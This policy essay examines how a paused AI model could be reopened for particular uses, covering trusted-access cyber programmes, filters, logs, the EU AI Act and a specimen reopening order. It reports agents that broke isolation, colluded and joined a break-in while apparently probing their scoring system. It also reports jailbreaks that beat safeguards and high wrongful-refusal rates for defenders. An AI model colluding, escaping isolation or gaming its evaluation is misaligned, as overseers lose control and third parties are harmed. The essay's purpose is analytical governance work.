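Economic theory gives some support to setting separate terms for separate uses. *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models how different sectors should adopt a technology while society is still learning about its dangers. Firms make poor adoption decisions if they do not bear all the harm they cause. A rule that treats every sector alike helps, but generally cannot produce the best result. This fits the part of the formula that varies between uses. A single rule for hospitals and office software will tend to be too strict for one or too loose for the other.

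In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster, the US Department of the Interior suspended deepwater drilling for six months. Perez recounts that a district judge blocked this "blanket moratorium" because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect, and an appeals court later ruled that this was not contempt of court.

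The judge's reasoning suits oil rigs better than it suits a single AI model. Rigs are separate machines, so inspectors can find one safe and another unsafe. The uses of an AI model all depend on the same model. Its developer can block the riskiest use, but if the model itself is unsafe, it endangers people for as long as any use is allowed.

### Who can consent for bystanders?

The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban. A companion web page, *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, objects that nobody has asked the wider public to consent to the danger, and favors pursuing the same benefits by other methods.

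Governments do regularly permit activities that endanger people who never agreed to them, such as flights over cities, and few people think each resident should have a veto. But the risk to a resident from aircraft is small and well measured, and the risk from F is neither. A government's permission is also a weaker justification when much of the possible harm would fall on people in other countries.

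The rules for research on children are stricter, because they require that the child stand to gain enough to justify the risk. A similar rule for bystanders would require that an ordinary person who never uses the model can expect to gain more from a particular use than they stand to lose. Urgent need would then count in favour of a use only if the people at risk share in the benefit. Hospital cyber defence might meet this standard, since almost anyone may need a hospital. Office agents would be less likely to meet it, because most of the gain goes to the firms that use them.

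### When the valuable use needs the dangerous ability

A model that is good at defending hospitals is good at finding flaws in software, a skill attackers also need. According to Perez, Anthropic addressed this in Fable 5 with classifiers that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Hospital defenders and drug researchers without access to Mythos 5 would therefore have lost the strongest model for much of the work where it was most useful to them.

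In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, if the damage from a technology is proportional to the productivity it adds, a technology that is expected to bring faster growth should spread more slowly. A larger benefit is then a weaker reason to reopen a use sooner than it seems, because it comes with a larger danger.

The usual answer is to restrict the model to known organisations and specific tools, which can lower e considerably. This lowers F less, because someone must still keep a version with weaker safeguards running. Regulators could also ask which parts of an urgent task need the paused model. A hospital under cyberattack may need it to find an unknown flaw, but staff or an older model can probably install the repair. Splitting the task this way reduces the time the dangerous version has to run, but it does not reduce the risk of storing it.

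### Claims of urgency

If urgent uses reopen first, everyone who wants the model has a reason to describe their use as urgent. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) points out that the people best placed to learn about a technology's harms and benefits, such as scientists and private laboratories, often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it. They therefore have little incentive to report what they really believe. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to meet the conditions for relaxing a limit, whatever the purpose of those conditions. Conversely, someone who wants the limit to continue may try to keep it in place after development has become safe.

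In 2003, doctors could check claims of urgent need. They could use laboratory tests to find out whether a child had a matched donor, medical records to see whether a transplant had failed, and hospital registries to see how many children survived transplants. No similar records show how well hospitals or drug companies manage without a particular AI model.

Regulators could create some of this evidence by requiring an applicant to try the best older model on the same task and letting outsiders compare the results. They could also make each permission expire unless the user showed that the predicted benefit had appeared. An applicant might choose tasks on which the older model does badly, so the outsiders should choose at least some of them. These checks take time, which is a drawback in an emergency, but an expiry date would limit the damage if a quick decision turned out to be wrong.

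### The deaths that a pause could cause

Bostrom argues that waiting is itself dangerous, since about 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live, and a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years by preventing ageing. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, building it increases life expectancy when

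(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33 percent.

Those limits come from comparing an immediate launch with no launch, whereas a pause only delays the launch. An average of 40 remaining years implies, in this model, that about 2.5 percent of people die each year. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, waiting a year is worthwhile if safety work reduces that risk below about 18 percent. The model probably overstates the share of people who would die early in a delay. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 1 percent of the world's population. At that rate, reducing the risk to about 19 percent would be enough. Bostrom himself favours a short pause in many cases, after developers have built a highly capable system and before they deploy it fully.

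A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objects that the comparison with surgery ignores the patient's own preferences, such as wanting the world not to end, and leaves the decision to a social planner. Bostrom expects people who are old or ill to prefer an earlier launch, other things being equal. But in *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58, calls the argument for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances and worries that AI could kill him before he turns 65. People's views on timing evidently depend on how likely they think a catastrophe is, as well as on how long they expect to live without AI.

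The catastrophe Bostrom considers would kill everyone, including people who never used the system, so it belongs mostly in F. He weighs F against all the benefits together, which does not show that one urgent use alone could justify it. He also doubts that systems just short of human-level general intelligence would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach people around the world. Reopening the model for medical research a few months early would therefore save far fewer lives than one would estimate from the daily death toll.

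He does allow that specialised uses of AI, short of full deployment, might lead to effective treatments for ageing. People could then wait much longer for a safer superintelligence, because fewer would die in the meantime. This is probably the best argument for putting medical research first, since it could make delaying other uses less harmful. The argument holds only if the research system has a much smaller F than the system people are waiting for.

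Others object that a pause in one country would have little effect. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* argues that an American moratorium would not bind foreign governments and companies, which would continue to build large systems. If a foreign developer is already running an equally dangerous model, the extra harm from running one more is smaller, so an urgent use at home is easier to justify. But every developer can make this argument about the others, so each might reasonably treat its own F as small while the total risk keeps growing.

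### Misuse and disobedience

Sorting by use works best against misuse, when a person asks a model for something harmful. A hospital's security team and a criminal gang may send similar requests, but a developer can check who they are before granting access. Most of this harm belongs in e, because it depends on which users and purposes the developer allows. But someone who steals the model can ignore every restriction on its use, so misuse of a stolen model belongs in F.

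Good results with a small group of approved users may also reveal little about what would happen with wider access. In a test Finke describes, paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers past a system's safeguards, and none succeeded in all 10 test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found methods that worked in all 10 within five days. A regulator who opened the hospital tier first and saw no misuse would have learned mainly that hospital users do not try to defeat the safeguards.

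Sorting by use helps less when a model acts against its instructions, because it can do so during an approved task. In the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and 700 of them took part in the attack, according to Perez. Outside investigators concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scoring system worked. Evaluations like this one would be high on most lists of uses to reopen, and Scher and colleagues name safety evaluations first among their possible exemptions.

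Perez also examined what was missing when nobody stopped a harmful AI system, using about 1,400 reported incidents that two language models had classified. Where a stop was possible but nobody had provided for it, what was missing for informational, economic and societal harms was mostly legal authority or institutions. For agentic systems, it was mostly technical means, although the database contained few such incidents. Permission for particular uses is a legal measure, so it is likely to do more to prevent the first group of harms than to stop disobedient agents.

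Limits on autonomy and tools reduce the danger from disobedience, but the uses that are safest by this measure may not be the ones people need most. A medical research agent that runs for days, writes its own software and sends instructions to a laboratory has many more chances to depart from its task than an office assistant that drafts a letter for someone to read. A regulator worried mainly about disobedience might therefore allow the office assistant first, even though the medical research is more valuable.

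## How could permitted AI uses be kept apart from forbidden ones?

A gene therapy trial treats named patients under a written protocol, with a limited supply of the vector and an ethics board that can refuse permission. A general-purpose AI model has none of these limits, and millions of people can use it at once, often for work its developer never considered. To reopen a paused model for one use, a regulator would need other ways to control who uses it, for what, and how much.

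| Safeguard | Counterpart in a trial | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on the customer | Named patients | Who is responsible for the account | What that person intends |
| Limits on tools, network access and outputs | The protocol | What the model can act on and return | What people later do with the results |
| Filters on requests | Rules on who may not be treated | The topic of a request | Why someone is asking |
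| Usage quotas | Countable supply | How much work the model does | Whether the work is permitted |
| Logs | Medical records | What users asked and what the model did | Anything done outside the service |
| Outside audit | Ethics board | Whether the records match the rules | Misuse that left no record |

None of these safeguards directly shows a user's purpose. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026) describes how two of its models responded to a request for a program that gets around a Mac's password prompts and decrypts the browser's cookies, the small files that can keep someone logged in to a website. The general model refused, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for approved security researchers, complied. A thief and a tester hired by the computer's owner could have typed the same request, so OpenAI relied on checking the customer beforehand.

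### Who gets the less restricted models?

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic upgraded Fable 5 and Mythos 5, again releasing one model under two levels of safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1 was for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 was for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) says only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at first. Fable 5.1's filters let users look for flaws in source code but block penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) and the writing of attack code, tbreak reported.

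Anthropic has since released another such pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. Filters can apparently block a few topics without much loss elsewhere. But defenders need help with the blocked topics, so they have to apply for trusted access, where the developer gives restricted capabilities only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked.

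OpenAI's trusted access programme, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three since October.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, for defensive work |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Specialised cybersecurity models and fewer refusals on the newest general models |
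| Anthropic's Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis and confirming flaws |
| Anthropic's Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing and writing attack code |
| Anthropic's Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |

Anthropic asks for more evidence at each higher level of access. An individual applying for Defense Access needs a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, a company's own testers must show that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance. They also need professional certificates, published work or a redacted test report.

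Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier with the US government. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify, and applicants must list what they cannot do with Red Team Access. The FDA's advisers similarly considered a child's other treatments in 2003. Anthropic made an exception for members of Project Glasswing, its first restricted release, and moved them into the top tier when that tier opened (*Project Glasswing*, 2026).

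OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Approved customers may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and they cannot pass on their access. The extra capabilities are off by default, so users must switch them on before making a request. According to OpenAI, Blue customers still had the standard safeguards on its newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, at the end of November. Red customers needed separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, its strongest cybersecurity model.

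Red access makes a large difference. OpenAI tested its models on advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or linking several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 percent of them. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5 percent with all its safeguards and 2.0 percent with Blue access, which removes the outer filters. Removing those filters had little effect because the model itself still refused nearly all of the requests.

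The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that GPT-6 Cyber found at least 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser, and that OpenAI spent $1.2 million on a search that covered 948 possible flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The reported results concern what the models can do, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how often approved customers misuse their access. A regulator would need to know that before copying either programme.

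Wrongful refusals are better documented. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many cyber defenders had faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Even GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier model for approved researchers, completed only 57.3 percent of OpenAI's advanced requests.

### What customer checks, filters and logs miss

Helton's *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares Anthropic's programme with the rules that make banks verify who opens an account. Banks must also learn each customer's normal activity so that they can spot anything unusual. An AI developer could do the same by comparing a hospital's requests with the work described in its application. This would work less well for a penetration testing firm, because its normal work looks like an attack.

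Filters interrupt many innocent people because attackers are rare. In June, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 sessions trigger a filter, and 50 of those involve attackers. Then 99 percent of the interrupted sessions involve no attacker, even if the filter caught every attack. tbreak reported that Fable 5.1 had about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than Fable 5. That figure alone doesn't show whether the newer safeguards raised fewer false alarms or missed more attacks.

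Auditors can use logs to check how a model was used only if the logs are kept. By default, Anthropic retains data from Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring. That may be too short, since a company can take months to discover a break-in. Some approved customers were already exempt from data retention, and Anthropic is letting them stay exempt for now, so an auditor may find no stored record of some of the least restricted use. Anthropic plans to offer automated monitoring of records that stay on the customer's own systems, which would help if auditors could also read those records.

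Limits on what a model can access and output depend less on the user's honesty. Anthropic's scanning product gives users only certain outputs, such as a description of a flaw or a proposed repair, and a person must approve each repair, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*. Security firms can get permission to use Claude for clients who receive only finished work and never prompt the model. But an attacker could use a description of an unrepaired flaw, so someone still has to check whose software the model is examining.

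### The EU sorts uses by how much is at stake

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI systems largely by intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas:

- biometrics;
- critical infrastructure;
- education;
- employment;
- essential services, such as credit and emergency care;
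- law enforcement;
- migration and border control;
- justice and democratic processes.

The Act imposes more duties on AI systems when the stakes are higher, but it does not let them reach the market sooner because the need is urgent. A company that sells a system for deciding which emergency patients to treat first must manage its risks, make it keep logs and design it for human oversight. The Act's recitals exclude tools used solely for cybersecurity from the safety components of critical infrastructure. A tool for defending hospital computers could therefore not be subject to the high-risk duties, even though a rule based on urgent need might allow it first.

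Those duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Article 6(3) lets providers exempt a system on the list if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person's assessment. Systems that profile individuals cannot be exempt. The provider decides whether a system qualifies, without needing an authority's approval. It must document its reasoning before selling the system and give that documentation to the authorities if they ask.

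Honest providers may also find it difficult to classify their uses. In 2023 the appliedAI Initiative, a German organisation, checked 106 business uses of AI against drafts of the EU AI Act. It judged 18 percent to be high-risk and 42 percent low-risk, and could not classify the other 40 percent. Self-assessment would be a poor basis for allowing a dangerous model back into use, because the company that profits from the use would decide the unclear cases.

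The rule in Article 25 of the Act would suit a reopening order better. A customer who puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use can take on the provider's legal duties. A hospital that used a reopened model for a purpose the order didn't permit could likewise become responsible for the consequences.

### How far medicines spread beyond their approved uses

The FDA restricts what a manufacturer may promote a medicine for, but American doctors can generally prescribe it for unapproved uses. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, studied 160 common drugs. They estimated that 21 percent of recorded uses in 2001 were unapproved, and that 73 percent of those had little or no scientific support. For gabapentin, an epilepsy drug, 83 percent of use was unapproved. These figures show how far use can drift from what was approved when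 only a label limits it, though data from a single year cannot show how quickly the drift occurred.

An unapproved use of a drug can be about as safe as an approved one when strong evidence supports it. In *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population*, Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues (2016) followed 46,021 patients in Quebec and found 19.7 adverse events per 10,000 patient-months for unapproved uses and 12.5 for approved ones. For unapproved uses supported by strong evidence, the rate was 13.2. An order that reopens an AI model should therefore include a procedure for adding permitted uses as evidence for them accumulates.

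Stricter programmes can fail too. Fast-acting fentanyl products can kill people whose bodies are not used to opioids, so the FDA required doctors, pharmacists and patients to enrol and confirm that they understood this. Rollman, Heyward and colleagues (2019) reviewed the agency's records in *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy for Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl Products*. In analyses of insurance claims, about 35 to 55 percent of patients who received the drugs were not used to opioids. Trusted access programmes also rely partly on signed declarations. But AI developers have an advantage because they can block a forbidden request as it arrives, whereas the FDA was not present when a doctor wrote a prescription.

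### A specimen reopening order

The order below is invented. A government has paused Model M, and a hospital network wants to use the model to find flaws in the network's software. The agency has already decided that it can accept the risks that would remain under any limit on use, such as theft of the model.

1. **Permitted use.** The network's security team may use Model M to find and repair flaws in the software that runs its patient records and intensive care equipment. It may not use the model for anything else or on anyone else's systems.
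2. **Proof that older tools fall short.** The agency's testers gave Model M and the best available model the same 100 flaws, half of them chosen by outsiders. The available model found 80. Model M found the same 80 and 10 more, three of which would let an attacker change a patient's record.
3. **Technical limits.** The developer must run Model M on its own servers, in a sandbox that contains a copy of the software and has no connection to the internet or to working hospital equipment. Up to 25 named employees may use it, each with a hardware security key. The model may return descriptions of flaws and proposed repairs, but not attack code. An employee must approve each repair.
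4. **Records and reports.** The developer must keep all requests, responses and actions for two years and give an outside auditor full access. It must report the number of sessions, blocked requests and repaired flaws every week. It must report any breach of this order within 24 hours.
5. **Expiry.** This order ends after 90 days. To renew it, the network must repeat the comparison in clause 2 with the best model then available.
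6. **Closure.** The developer must stop Model M within 30 minutes if the model tries to leave the sandbox, if anyone uses it outside clause 1, if monitoring fails, or if someone may have copied the model's files. The agency must close the order if an available model comes within three flaws of Model M's score. Only the agency may allow a restart.

Clause 1 defines the use by the software the model works on, because an auditor can check that more easily than anyone's intentions. The agency could ask the network to prove it controls the software before the developer loads a copy. Anthropic already does something similar with cloud accounts. An account's administrator must run a command to show the account is theirs.

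The difference in clause 2 is unlikely to be luck. One model found 10 flaws that the other missed, and the other found none that the first missed. If the two models were equally good, a result this one-sided would occur about once in 500 tests. The test could still mislead if the 100 flaws were unlike those in the hospital's own software.

Clause 3 makes the model less useful, since attack code is often the best proof that a flaw is real. The model could instead run the attack inside the sandbox and report only whether it worked. The limit of 25 users comes from Anthropic's top tier. It does not limit the amount of work, because one employee can start many sessions, so the agency might also set a quota on computing power.

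Clause 6 uses the 30-minute limit that OpenAI set for serious alerts. OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September 2026, so the agency should test Model M's automatic stop before the order takes effect.

### Who would rule on applications?

Developers currently make most of these decisions. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) says they are becoming a new centre of power because they help choose which defenders get the strongest tools. A developer knows its model best, but it also earns money from the customers it approves. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Applicants it rejects can reapply after seven days.

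A public agency would be better suited to decide on applications, advised by an outside committee that includes people who bear the risk without using the model. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could run the comparison tests, since it has already tested Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, which suggests that identity checks need not delay an emergency application, though the tests in clause 2 would take longer.

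The agency would need clear legal authority, which existing American law may not provide. The Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Mayer Brown notes that three of the department's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had treated remote access to cloud software as outside those controls if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would add the power to control remote access.

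Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it is hard to call prompting Fable a release of the technology, because the user never receives its source code or its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The department could reply that a foreign company might train a copy on large numbers of the model's answers, but the essay argues that this possibility is probably not enough. A customer sued on 23 June to overturn the order, and the department revoked it a week later, according to Digital Policy Alert.

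Even a valid export control would sort users mainly by nationality and location, so it would restrict a Canadian nurse using the model for permitted work but not an American criminal. To issue a reopening order, the agency needs a law that lets it halt a model, permit named uses on conditions, inspect the developer's systems and records, fine anyone who breaks the conditions, and withdraw permission for a use immediately. The law should also give developers and applicants a quick appeal, since a mistaken closure could leave a hospital exposed.

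### Models that anyone can run

A reopening order works only while the developer controls the servers that run the model. Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. Users of an open-weight model can remove its filters and keep no logs, and the developer cannot cut them off. Revoking the order would not delete the copies they had already downloaded.

A government could still regulate companies that host the model for others and punish people who use it for crimes, but it could not enforce clauses 3 to 6 against someone running a private copy. American export rules may also stop applying, because they exempt software that is already widely available, according to the essay in Harvard Law Review. The agency would have to decide before publication whether it could accept every use of the model, including forbidden ones.

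Open-weight models also weaken the case for restricting other models. Some security researchers complain that limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, The Vanguard USA reported. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*. If an open-weight model matched Model M, attackers could use the open-weight model freely, and the order would mainly restrict the hospital.
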